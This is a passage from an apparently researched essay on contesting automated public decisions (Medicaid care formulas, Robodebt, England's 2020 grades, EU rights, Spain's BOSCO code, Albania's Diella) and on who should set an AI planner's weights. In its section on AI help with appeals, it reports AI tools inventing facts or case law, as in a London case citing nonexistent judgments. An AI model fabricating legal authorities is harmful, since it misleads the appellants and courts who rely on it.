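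None of these complaints can increase the number of homes. If 400 people apply for 100 homes, 300 will still have nowhere to live even if the agency corrects every mistake in its files. Eric Rice, a CESTTRR researcher, described the tools he was trying to improve as a product of "a failed system" that does not spend enough on the problem. Applicants who want more homes to be available have to raise that with the people who set the housing budget.

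## Appealing against a single decision

Chantel Jones got a home in Los Angeles because a case manager she trusted asked her the survey questions again. A formal appeal shouldn't depend on the luck of having such a case manager. For an appeal to work, the agency has to tell people about the decision, give reasons they can check and show them the data it used. They need a chance to correct the data, and a reviewer who can depart from the program's output. The reviewer has to decide in time, and a successful appeal has to lead to a remedy.

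Four governments failed at one or more of these steps. Arkansas and Idaho used formulas to ration care for disabled people, Australia used one to reclaim welfare payments, and England used one to award exam grades. These formulas were all simple by the standards of current AI.

### Notice and reasons

In Arkansas, Medicaid (public health insurance for Americans on low incomes) pays carers to help disabled people wash, eat and get out of bed. Nurses used to decide how many hours each person needed, commonly up to 56 a week, according to a case summary by Midpage (2017). In 2016 the state switched to an algorithm that put people into tiers with fixed hours. Seven recipients sued, alleging an average cut of 43 per cent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. A cut of that size would reduce 56 hours to about 32.

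The seven plaintiffs won because the state had not made clear, when it consulted the public on its new rules, that the method of assessment would change. In February 2017, a court stopped the agency from cutting their hours. The state's supreme court upheld the order that November and held that the plaintiffs did not have to go through the agency's own appeals first. In May 2018, a judge barred the agency from using the algorithm for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*.

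Individual notices were inadequate too. A federal judge ruled that Arkansas could not reduce the care of Ethel Jacobs, who had Alzheimer's disease, until it adequately explained why. She died eleven days later at 90 (Davis, *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*).

In 2011, Idaho cut the care budgets of many adults with developmental disabilities and sent them notices listing factors that might have affected the amount. The resulting case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, is ongoing. The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014) quotes the judge, Lynn Winmill, objecting that the notice did not explain "which combination of factors actually affected each participant's budget". The ACLU of Idaho, which represents the participants, says the state had called its reasons for the cuts trade secrets. Boise State Public Radio's *Judge Halts Idaho Medicaid Cuts After ACLU Lawsuit* (2014) reported that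 Winmill's 2014 order restored about $16 million in assistance.

Idaho could easily have given useful reasons, because its program only added and subtracted. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes the budget of one plaintiff, K.C. The program started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation to reach $30,167.94 before further adjustments. A notice listing each year's figures side by side would have shown her which line had changed and what to check.

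### Seeing the data and correcting it

Idaho's assessors scored people's abilities and behaviour in a booklet of about 20 pages, copied the scores onto worksheets by hand and added them up. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at the questions and answers but not copy them, and the agency kept the booklet out of appeal hearings to protect the publisher's copyright and the test's confidentiality. Someone who spotted a scoring mistake therefore had no way to prove it. In 2016 the court ruled that this violated participants' right to due process.

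Some mistakes come from how the program was built, so people cannot find them in their own files. Idaho started with 3,512 records to build its formula, but so many were wrong or incomplete that its software could use only 733. In Arkansas, the lawsuit revealed that the company implementing the algorithm had not properly accounted for diabetes and cerebral palsy. The Markup (2020) reports that this reduced hours of care for hundreds of people. A woman with cerebral palsy could have confirmed that her form was correct and still lost care. The state could have shown her how many hours the program gave her with and without the diagnosis, even without releasing the source code.

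Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, left welfare recipients to correct the government's figures. The program took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging would assign her an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden that income while on benefits.

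Old payslips would have cleared her, but the scheme went as far back as 2010–11. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that some people could not respond to the letters because of disability or distress. The scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023), and several people took their own lives while the government pursued them for false debts.

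The government cancelled England's summer exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. Teachers estimated the grade each pupil would have got and ranked the pupils in each subject. For most classes, the exam regulator, Ofqual, then calculated a set of grades from the school's past results and its pupils' earlier attainment, and assigned them in rank order. If a class of 20 was due two A grades, the pupil ranked third got a B, however good her work was. When the A-level results came out on 13 August, nearly 40 per cent of grades were lower than the teachers' estimates.

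A pupil could not appeal against her rank, and there was no exam paper to mark again. Only her school could appeal, and only over wrong data or a procedural mistake. Ministers promised that good results in practice exams could support an appeal. Ofqual published rules for this on 15 August but withdrew them within hours. After protests, the government dropped the formula on 17 August, four days after results came out, and let every pupil keep the higher of the formula's grade and her school's. This corrected grades that the appeal rules would mostly have left unchanged.

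### A reviewer who can change the result

Idaho once let its staff reconsider the program's budgets, and they raised 62 per cent of those they reviewed. The state then replaced this process with one in which a manager could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it. Neither the legislature nor the agency defined the phrase, and people who lost received no reasons. They could then go to a hearing, but the hearing officer had no power to change a budget.

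The agency estimated that the program gave an inadequate budget to 10 to 15 per cent of participants, or roughly 360 to 540 people. Many of them would have struggled to appeal. Hearings usually took two to four hours, after many hours of preparation, and 859 participants in the program had neither a legal guardian nor a close relative living with them. When a lawyer asked a manager how the agency ensured that people without support could appeal, she answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything."

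Arkansas could not simply go back to having nurses set care hours after the 2018 ruling, because the federal Medicaid office had approved the state's program on the understanding that an objective tool would set them. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* quotes the office's instruction that the state "may not use nurse discretion to allocate attendant care hours". Such a rule is reasonable because two nurses may give the same person different hours. But a state could use the formula for everyone's first allocation and still let a nurse depart from it on appeal, with written reasons that others could compare.

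### Deadlines and the meantime

Some people die before they can win an appeal. In a report on Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose over standard public insurance, Ross and Herman quote an executive of a New York hospital for the dying. He said that patients with about three months to live faced appeals lasting up to two and a half years.

A deadline helps, and so does leaving the old arrangement in place until the reviewer decides. Suppose an agency wants to cut a woman's care from 40 hours a week to 28. If she loses the 12 hours immediately and wins her appeal after six months, she has gone without about 312 hours of help that nobody can restore. Letting her keep the hours while she waits prevents that loss and gives the agency a reason to hurry, because it pays for the delay.

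Americans on Medicaid have a right to keep their existing care during an appeal if they file in time, but Arkansas repeatedly ignored it. After the state introduced a different assessment system in 2019, it ended one person's care and cut two others' by about 30 per cent. All three appealed immediately and asked to keep their hours, but the agency made the cuts anyway. They skipped meals, fell and missed medical treatment. This account comes from their lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas, who say they had warned the agency about the problem at least 18 times since 2016 (*Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements*, 2023).

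In December 2022 a federal appeals court allowed the three to sue state officials personally. They settled in 2023 for $460,000, including legal costs, and the agency agreed to change its appeal procedures for the roughly 11,000 people in the program.

### When a win changes nothing for anyone else

Many Australians won their appeals against Robodebt. *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, from the Department of Social Services, records the minister Bill Shorten telling parliament that an administrative tribunal had found income averaging wrong in 424 cases. Shorten was attacking the party that had run the scheme, but he was citing the findings of a royal commission, a public inquiry with legal powers. That is about one ruling for every 900 people who paid money they didn't owe.

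The agency lost these cases and kept averaging everyone else's income. It could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, but that would have made the rulings public. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the commission's finding that the agency "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions".

The manager of the agency's appeals branch admitted that she had never read the key 2017 ruling. She said that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is about 33 decisions per employee, so the branch probably could have. It needed somebody responsible for noticing that hundreds of people were winning for the same reason.

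The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government identify important tribunal rulings, report them to senior officials and publish them. It also recommended that staff stop collecting a person's debt while they dispute it. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle.

Compensation has taken much longer. SBS News' *Government to pay further $475m to robodebt victims in class action settlement* puts the first settlement, in 2020, at more than A$1.8 billion, most of it refunds and cancelled debts. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026. People who want an individual assessment of their losses will have to wait until at least mid-2028, about 12 years after the first letters.

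Idaho promised a new formula instead. Its 2017 settlement set a two-year goal, and the court later set a June 2022 deadline. The state chose a replacement, but the publisher refused to let participants see the manual. After the court ruled that participants must be able to see it, the publisher withdrew. In the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), Winmill held the agency in contempt for missing the deadline but acknowledged its serious efforts. ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool* (2025) shows that the state was still choosing a tool that September. It had none in use by April 2026, according to Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026).

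In the meantime, the settlement lets participants go back to the budget they had under the previous system if it was higher. They also gained the right to copy the scoring booklet, as The National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho* explains, and the state agreed to train and pay people to help with appeals.

### When someone else already has the place

Australia could give people their money back, but an agency that has wrongly refused someone a flat may already have another tenant living in it. In the housing example, the two flats went to Cy, who had 15 need points, and Di, who had 12. Suppose Bo appeals and shows that his score should have been 13, not 7. He should have been given Di's flat, but Di did nothing wrong, and evicting her would be cruel.

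The agency could give Bo the next vacancy. If it had scored him correctly, Cy and Bo would have got the first two flats and Di the third. With this remedy, the same three people still get homes, and Ada, the fourth applicant, is no worse off. Bo loses only time, and the agency could pay for a room while he waits.

This remedy depends on another vacancy coming up soon. It doesn't help a patient who needs a liver this week, which is one reason doctors ask review boards for extra points before an organ becomes available. An agency can instead reserve places for successful appeals. But if it reserves three flats and only one appeal succeeds, two stay empty while people sleep in shelters.

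Some services can make room for people who win an appeal. In England, an independent panel can order a full school to admit another child, which in a class of 30 reduces each pupil's share of the teacher's time by about 3 per cent. The universities had to expand much more in 2020, because thousands of grades went up after they had given places to other applicants. The government lifted its limits on student numbers, even for medicine, and Durham University offered money to students who would start a year later. Such delays leave fewer places for the next year's applicants.

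If a place has lost its value by the time the person wins the appeal, compensation may be the only remedy left. It is a poor substitute for a kidney transplant, but it gives the agency a financial reason to make fewer mistakes.

### How many mistakes appeals catch

Suppose a program makes a million decisions and gets 2 per cent of them wrong. If 5 per cent of the 20,000 people affected by those errors appeal, and 60 per cent of those who appeal win, appeals correct 600 mistakes and leave 19,400 in place.

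The agency could also check 2,000 decisions chosen at random. It should find about 40 mistakes, though by chance the number would usually vary between 28 and 52. If 25 of the 40 concerned people with diabetes, the agency would have good reason to look for a fault in how their cases are decided. Fixing that fault and recalculating everyone's result would correct about 12,500 decisions.

Random checks are worse at finding rare faults. More than half of such samples would contain no case of a fault that affected 300 people in a million. But if 5 per cent of those 300 appealed, 15 appeals would have the same cause, and a reviewer who sorted appeals by diagnosis might notice. An agency therefore needs both methods, and someone who can work out the right answer without the program.

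Medicare Advantage shows how few people appeal. In 2023, insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance, according to the health policy organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7 per cent of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7 per cent of those. That makes about 306,000 reversals, while about 2.8 million refusals went unchallenged. If a tenth of the unchallenged refusals were wrong, they would include almost as many mistakes as the appeals corrected.

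Nobody knows the true proportion of wrong decisions, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. Critics of nH Predict, a program that estimates how much care patients need after leaving hospital, have cited a 90 per cent reversal rate as its error rate. The American Council on Science and Health's *The AIgorithm That Said No* points out that the two do not directly correspond. If another 1,000 people in the example of a million decisions appealed against correct decisions and lost, reviewers would reverse 30 per cent of the decisions they saw, although the program was wrong only 2 per cent of the time.

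### Whether human reviewers correct the program

Reviewers can also make mistakes or simply approve whatever the program produced. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three groups that qualified for different kinds of help. Clerks could change the result but did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases. In the United States, the advocate David Lipschutz said that a supposedly "suggestive" result from the programs Medicare Advantage insurers use becomes "a hard-and-fast rule" for staff, according to an article by Ross and Herman reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

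A low rate of changes could also mean that a program is usually right. A technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a better test. Staff there use a risk score to help decide which calls about possible child abuse to investigate, and for a time the system showed them some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although they did not know about the fault. They could see other information about the family, which probably helped them notice that something was wrong.

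That result is encouraging, but it comes from one office whose staff had the time and authority to disagree. An agency could test its own reviewers by slipping in cases with known mistakes. If they corrected only 10 of 50, their approval would be weak evidence that a decision was correct.

### The European rules

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the first two exceptions, people can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions has to include suitable safeguards, so a public planner's appeal process would depend heavily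 on how legislators wrote them.

The word "solely" seemed to let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee sign off on every result. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a low score. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

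In February 2025 the same court ruled on what counts as an explanation. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court said she was entitled to understand which of her data the credit check had used and how. Giving her a complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see. Idaho's participants spent years in court to get something similar.

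Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision and the main reasons for it. The right covers high-risk uses such as deciding who gets public benefits or a school place, even if a human made the final decision, but it does not entitle anyone to a different decision. The Act sets 2 August 2026 as the right's start date, but EU lawmakers have since moved to postpone the main duties on high-risk systems to December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it relies on the definition of a high-risk system, which is in the same chapter as the duties, so it is doubtful how much use the right will be before then.

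### AI help with appeals

Language models have made it much easier to write an appeal. By 2025, services such as Fight Health Insurance and Counterforce Health were drafting letters for Americans whose insurers had refused to pay for treatment. It is hard to tell whether these letters are better than what patients would have written themselves. Even an 80 per cent success rate would not show that they are, because Medicare Advantage patients were already winning about that share of their appeals. The greater benefit may be that more people appeal.

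In the example of a million decisions, suppose AI help raised the share of wronged people who appeal from 5 to 25 per cent. Reviewers would then correct 3,000 mistakes instead of 600, and 17,000 would stand. Even if all the wronged people appealed, 8,000 mistakes would stand unless the reviewers also became more accurate. The 980,000 people whose decisions were correct could use the same help too. If 1 per cent of them appealed, reviewers would receive another 9,800 cases, and people with good cases might wait longer.

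AI-written appeals can also contain invented facts or law. In June 2025 the High Court in London considered a case against Haringey council in which a homeless man's barrister had cited five judgments that did not exist. The court concluded that she had either made them up deliberately or used AI and denied it. Someone appealing without a lawyer would be even less likely to notice that an AI had invented something.

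Agencies could use language models too, for example to sort appeals and tribunal rulings by the reason people gave. A model could have read the Australian tribunal's 13,000 decisions a year and flagged that one argument kept winning. Officials who preferred not to know could have ignored that as well, but they could no longer have used the number of decisions as an excuse.

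## Challenging the objective itself

Suppose a 30-year-old British liver patient appeals because livers keep going to patients in their sixties. The reviewer finds that her blood results are right and her score was calculated correctly, so he rejects her appeal. But her complaint is that the score ignores everything after year five, which he has no power to change. If he made an exception for her, every other young patient could demand the same one, and he would have rewritten the objective on his own.

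To change the objective, a patient would have to find out what it is, show how it affects patients in general, propose a better one, and persuade a body with the power to adopt it. Few people can do all of this alone. She knows how long she has waited, but she would need records of thousands of patients to see that young people wait longer and to work out who would lose under her own proposal.

### The source code of BOSCO

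Spaniards on low incomes can get a discount on their electricity bills. AlgorithmWatch's *Spain* valued the discount at €137 a year for someone earning less than €470 a month. To check whether an applicant qualifies, the electricity company enters their details into a government computer program called BOSCO, which returns a yes or a no without giving reasons for a refusal.

In 2018 Civio, a Madrid group that campaigns for open government, asked for BOSCO's specifications, test results and source code. Spain's transparency council granted access to the specifications and test results but refused the code, citing intellectual property, and two courts upheld the refusal. Civio (2025) recounts that a ministry official had warned that intruders might steal applicants' personal data or use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency.

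The Supreme Court overruled both courts on 11 September 2025 and ordered the state to hand over the code. The judges reasoned in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (Tribunal Supremo, 2025) that a general description of the program is not enough, because only the code shows whether its instructions match the law. They added that automation repeats a mistake across many cases, and that applicants who get no reasons will struggle to detect one. They found the security risks too vaguely described to outweigh these reasons for disclosure. The intellectual property argument was weak because the state owned the program and was not selling it.

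Despite the order, Civio still had not received the code at the end of 2025, and it made enforcing the ruling a goal for 2026. Other authorities have also resisted disclosure. Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (2026) reports that Galicia's regional government was refusing to share the model behind an AI system that matches unemployed people with jobs. The government argued that it would lose its return on investment if it published the model, and cited unspecified security problems.

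The ruling also does not change individual refusals. El Derecho's *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo* explains that a rejected applicant has to use consumer protection law, because the electricity company makes the final decision about the bill.

The code also won't explain everything that is wrong with the discount. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) reported that only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were receiving it, and attributed this partly to the software. But many people had never applied. Seven years later, according to CostedeOportunidad's *El bono social eléctrico*, more than half of entitled households were still not receiving it. The income limits are already published in regulations, so someone who thinks they are too low has to persuade the government to change them.

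### Italy's teacher assignments

In 2015 Italy began hiring teachers on a large scale and used a program to assign them to provinces and types of school. Some teachers ended up hundreds of kilometres from home, or teaching an age group they had not chosen. Nobody could tell them why, and several went to court.

In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, annulled the challenged assignments. It held that if nobody could understand how the program had allocated the places, that alone made the procedure unlawful. The judges treated the algorithm as an administrative rule written in mathematical form. The ministry therefore had to explain in words the legal rule behind the formula, and courts could review that rule like any other.

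That December the same court dismissed a ministry appeal about a similar program that had handled transfers of teachers already in post. It accepted that a public body may use an algorithm, but only if people can find out how it works, an official can check and overrule the result, and the algorithm does not discriminate. Italy wrote these conditions into its public procurement code in 2023.

The Spanish court ordered disclosure but did not change any results, whereas the Italian court's April ruling cancelled results because nobody had explained them. The Italian approach gives a ministry a stronger reason to keep its rules understandable, since it risks having to redo the whole allocation. But the judges did not say how much a teacher's seniority should count against her distance from home, so the ministry could have kept the same weights and explained them better.

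### Who can change the weights

A legislature is the most obvious body to set the main weights. In the United States, Congress writes such weights into the law that distributes federal aid to school districts with poor children. One of the formulas counts each poor child up to four times if the district has a high poverty rate, or up to three times if it has a large number of poor children, and uses whichever method gives the district more. A district with 50,000 poor children, 15 per cent of all its children, gets an average weight of about 2.5 per poor child. A small district with 500 poor children, 30 per cent of all its children, gets about 1.6.

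Critics have objected for years that these weights favour big districts over poorer ones. When Congress rewrote the law in 2015, it kept the weights and ordered a study of them. Large districts can afford lobbyists and have many legislators representing their voters. Members of Congress can also obtain estimates of what each district would receive, which tempts them to vote for the formula that pays their own districts most.

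An expiry date forces a new vote even if the winners don't want one. Germany's states share tax revenue under a formula that counts each resident of Berlin, Hamburg and Bremen as 1.35 people, to allow for the extra costs of a city. The previous rules expired at the end of 2019. The federal and state governments negotiated new ones that kept the 1.35 weighting, and every state gained because the federal government agreed to contribute roughly €10 billion more a year. Only the federal government represented federal taxpayers in the negotiations.

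The new German rules have no fixed end, but after 2030 the federal government, the federal parliament or any three states can demand talks, and the rules lapse if no new law is in force within five years. Requiring a demand avoids reopening a formula that everyone accepts, but the deadline gives an advantage to whoever would suffer least if the rules lapsed.

Public comment is open to far more people. NICE, the body that decides which drugs England's health service should pay for, compares a drug's cost with the years of healthy life it is likely to add. In 2022, after public consultations, it replaced its extra weight for end-of-life treatments with weights of 1.2 or 1.7 for severe illness. In 2024 it rejected Enhertu, a drug for a type of advanced breast cancer that qualified for only 1.2. Cancer charities then campaigned to change the weights, since a correct calculation with the existing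 ones would still have led to rejection.

Drug companies have the money and staff to answer every consultation. The patients who would lose treatment if NICE spent more on a new cancer drug cannot organise, because they do not know that they are the ones who would lose it. Companies can also go directly to ministers. In December 2025, after pressure from the industry, Britain agreed in a trade deal with the United States to raise NICE's usual limit per year of healthy life from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000.

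A citizens' assembly addresses the problem of who turns up by choosing members at random and paying them to attend. In 2019 France asked 150 people to propose ways of cutting its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 per cent from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". One of their 149 proposals was to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the trip in under four hours. Airlines and regional politicians objected, and the law that parliament passed in 2021 set the limit at two and a half hours, which spared most routes. When the members met to grade the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

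The lobbying was most effective after the assembly had reported, when its members no longer had any power. The government had also set the assembly's objective, the 40 per cent target, before it met. An assembly deliberating on an AI planner's weights would need the right to question the list of criteria and a commitment from the legislature to vote on its proposals unaltered.

Elected boards let the users of a service keep control between consultations. From 1970, about 30 local boards, elected by parents and other residents, ran New York City's primary and middle schools. About one in seven eligible people voted in the first election, and about one in twenty by the 1990s. Because so few people voted, candidates backed by the teachers' union or local political clubs won many of the seats. Some boards were also notorious for handing out jobs. The state legislature abolished the boards in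 2002 and gave the mayor control.

Courts can help groups that would lose any election, if the objective breaks a law. German universities used to reserve a fifth of their places in medicine for the applicants who had waited longest, and by 2017 the wait had passed seven years, longer than the degree itself. Two rejected applicants sued. In December 2017 the Constitutional Court told legislators to limit the effect of waiting, make school grades from different states comparable, and stop universities from selecting on grades alone. The states abolished the waiting quota and created a smaller one for applicants who showed aptitude in ways other than grades.

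The German judges ruled out some weights and left the choice among the others to legislators. That seems the right division of labour, though it means that courts can't strike down an objective just because it is foolish. Groups that can pay for repeated lawsuits also have an advantage, because they can wait for sympathetic cases and settle those they might lose.

I would favour setting an AI planner's main weights through legislation with an expiry date, after a citizens' assembly and public comment. User boards are better suited to local details that members can see for themselves.

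### A table for public debate

All of these bodies need to see what they are choosing between. Suppose a housing agency has 100 flats to allocate next year and 250 applicants in four groups. The agency scores each group from 0 to 10 on three criteria.

| Group | Applicants | Need | Waiting time | Children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People sleeping rough | 60 | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Disabled people in unsuitable homes | 40 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
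| Overcrowded families | 80 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Longest-waiting applicants | 70 | 3 | 10 | 0 |

The agency could publish the following table before anyone votes. The three weights are percentages, in the order need, waiting time and children.

| Option | Weights | Rough sleepers | Disabled people | Families | Longest-waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's rule | 40, 50, 10 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 70 |
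| Need first | 70, 20, 10 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Children first | 40, 20, 40 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Need first, with 25 flats reserved for families | 70, 20, 10 | 60 | 15 | 25 | 0 |

Compared with today's rule, "need first" gives rough sleepers 60 more flats and disabled people 10 more, all taken from the people who have waited longest. Reserving 25 flats for families would take all 25 from disabled people, rather than a few from each group, because disabled people rank just below rough sleepers.

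The table should also show how close each result is to changing. If the weight on children stays at 10, moving two points from waiting time to need, which raises need from 47 to 49, shifts 60 flats from the longest-waiting to rough sleepers. Real applicants vary within each group, so the change would be more gradual. But people about to argue over a weight should know whether a two-point change matters.

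The Netherlands has published something similar since 1986. Before elections, parties can submit their manifestos to the CPB, a government economics bureau. It uses its models to estimate the effects on the budget, jobs and the purchasing power of different groups, and publishes the results. Voters can then compare promises on the same basis. Critics complain that parties design their promises to do well in the models, and that effects the models leave out get less attention.

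### Competing plans from rival models

Whoever writes the table decides which options are in it. For example, none of the four options above divides the flats between rough sleepers and the people who have waited longest. AI could let a tenants' union or a disability charity cheaply produce its own plan from the agency's data, and the law could require the agency to publish any plan that allocates no more flats than are available.

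Rival models would also help to separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. Suppose the agency's model predicts that 20 of the 60 rough sleepers would lose their flats within a year, and a charity's model predicts 5. The two models might produce different plans even with the same weights, and a trial could show which prediction was better. If the models made the same predictions but used different weights, no trial could settle the disagreement, and people would have to vote on the weights. The simplest way to tell these cases apart is to have each team run its model with every set of weights in the table.

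A second team might also have caught the blood group mistake in the American lung simulations. But two models trained on the same faulty records could make the same mistake. Groups with more money could buy better models and more persuasive presentations, so the agency would have to give every group access to the same data and enough computing time to use it.

### Objections

People need to rely on the rules. Someone who has waited six years for a flat under today's rule would lose her place if the city adopted "need first", and the next council might switch back. Majority votes can also cycle, as Condorcet showed. One reply is to allow changes only at fixed intervals and phase them in. When Germany abolished its waiting quota for medicine, it let time already spent waiting count for another two years. But slow changes prolong the harm from a bad objective, so an urgent repair needs a faster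 procedure and an early expiry date.

A majority could also use its votes against a smaller group. Suppose the 250 applicants voted on the table's options two at a time, each choosing the option that gave their own group more flats and abstaining if both gave it the same number. "Need first" with flats reserved for families would beat every other option. Under it, disabled people would get half as many flats as they do now, and the longest-waiting would get none.

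A constraint that no vote on the weights can override would protect groups that the weights disadvantage. If every group had to get at least 10 flats, the winning plan would give 10 to the people who have waited longest, taking 5 from rough sleepers and 5 from disabled people. Federal law against age discrimination similarly stopped the American kidney committee from matching patients to donors by age.

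Someone still has to set the amount that a right guarantees. In 2010 Germany's Constitutional Court held that human dignity, which the constitution protects even from amendment, entitles everyone to a minimum standard of living. It found that parliament had calculated welfare benefits badly and ordered it to recalculate them openly and consistently. The court did not name an amount, and parliament's new calculation raised the monthly payment for a single adult from €359 to €364.

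The hardest objection to an AI planner is that voters could not understand it. BOSCO applies written rules, so a programmer can compare its code with the law. A neural network's code mostly describes how to multiply numbers, and its behaviour depends on billions of learned values that nobody can check against the law in that way. Publishing the code and the learned values would still leave people unsure whether the planner followed the weights they had voted for.

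Voters can judge a table of the network's results without reading the network, just as they can judge the CPB's results without reading its equations, but they need independent testers to check the network. A disclosure law for AI planners should therefore give these testers the right to run the system on invented cases and with different weights. A tester could submit two applicants who differ only in how long they have waited, and see whether the difference in their scores matches the weight the legislature chose.

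## Making someone answerable for the planner

A tester who finds that an AI planner has departed from the weights the legislature chose needs to know whom to tell. Nobody can vote a program out of office or sue it for damages, so some person or body has to answer for what the planner does and have the power to correct it.

### What each party should be able to show

Four parties usually share control of such a system, and each controls something the others cannot vouch for.

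| Party | What it controls | What it should be able to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Minister | Objective, weights and constraints | The signed text in force on any date |
| Agency | Data and daily operation | A record of every decision and every override |
| Supplier | The program that applies the weights | The version in use on any date, in a form that still runs |
| Model's developer | Training of the underlying AI model | What changed between versions, and the test results |

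Suppose a housing agency refuses a woman a flat on 3 March, after the council changed the weights on 1 March and the supplier installed a new model on 2 March. When the agency reruns her case, she gets the flat with the new weights and the old model, but not with the old weights and the new model. The new model caused the refusal, so the supplier has to explain it. If nobody had saved the old versions, the council and the supplier could have kept blaming each other. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, but their users need only keep those logs for six months, and Robodebt took years to reach a court.

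Overrides need their own log, because a fair formula does not protect applicants if an official can change the result with a phone call. The log should record the official's name, the reason for the override and the applicant who lost the flat.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his cabinet. Diella had started that January as a chatbot on a government website. Rama promised that public tenders, in which firms compete for government contracts, would become "100% incorruptible".

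The decree appointing Rama made him responsible for Diella's "establishment and functioning", according to Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*. The later decree naming the ministers left Diella out. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that Albania's constitution requires every minister to be a natural person. Although Rama is formally responsible for Diella, the government had published nothing about its training data, code or human supervision, and DW found no evidence that Diella made any decisions.

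Diella's role in tenders was still mostly a plan in late 2026. In a November speech reproduced in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Rama said work on a new electronic procurement system was about to begin. Diella would supervise the technical specifications, price limits and evaluation of bids, while people would keep making the decisions. 24 Orë's *Rama* reported the same month that he was aiming for procurement run entirely through AI. These aims conflict unless the government says which steps will still need a human signature.

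The timetable is unclear too. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* reports that the economy minister expects AI to enter procurement by autumn of next year. Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reports her saying in October 2026 that it would start that autumn. Rama's speech fits the later date better.

Prosecutors have been investigating the state agency that built Diella. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reported measures against eight people, including the agency's director. Prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that prosecutors had indicted nobody by August 2026 and that the suspect tenders did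 not include Diella's development.

An AI that scored every bid correctly would not stop officials from rigging the specifications. An official who wants a particular firm to win could specify laptops under 1.2 kilograms, which only that firm sells, and the AI would correctly pick that firm. Rama's plan to have Diella supervise specifications could help, but only if the people who run Diella don't also write them.

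Rama said in his speech that 23 per cent of Albanian contracts in 2025 attracted only one bid, compared with 32.3 per cent in the EU. An auditor could track the Albanian share, which should fall if the new system opens tenders to more firms, though the auditor would have to check that the extra bidders were real competitors.

It can also be hard to know whom to sue, as a case in Albania illustrates. In February 2026 the actor Anila Bisha went to court, alleging that Diella used her face and voice without permission, which the government denies. According to DW, the defendants are the Council of Ministers, the agency, a private supplier and Rama. A firm that lost a contract because of a faulty evaluation might also have to sue several parties.

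### Contracts and grants in the United States

In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for veterans, had about 90,000 contracts. The day after he started work, Sahil Lavingia, an engineer with the cost-cutting team called the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), wrote a program to sort them. He told ProPublica that nobody could have done the review by hand in that time.

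That is doubtful. The review would have meant reading 3,000 contracts a day. At half an hour each, that would have occupied about 190 people for a month. The department employs more than 400,000, though few of them know procurement.

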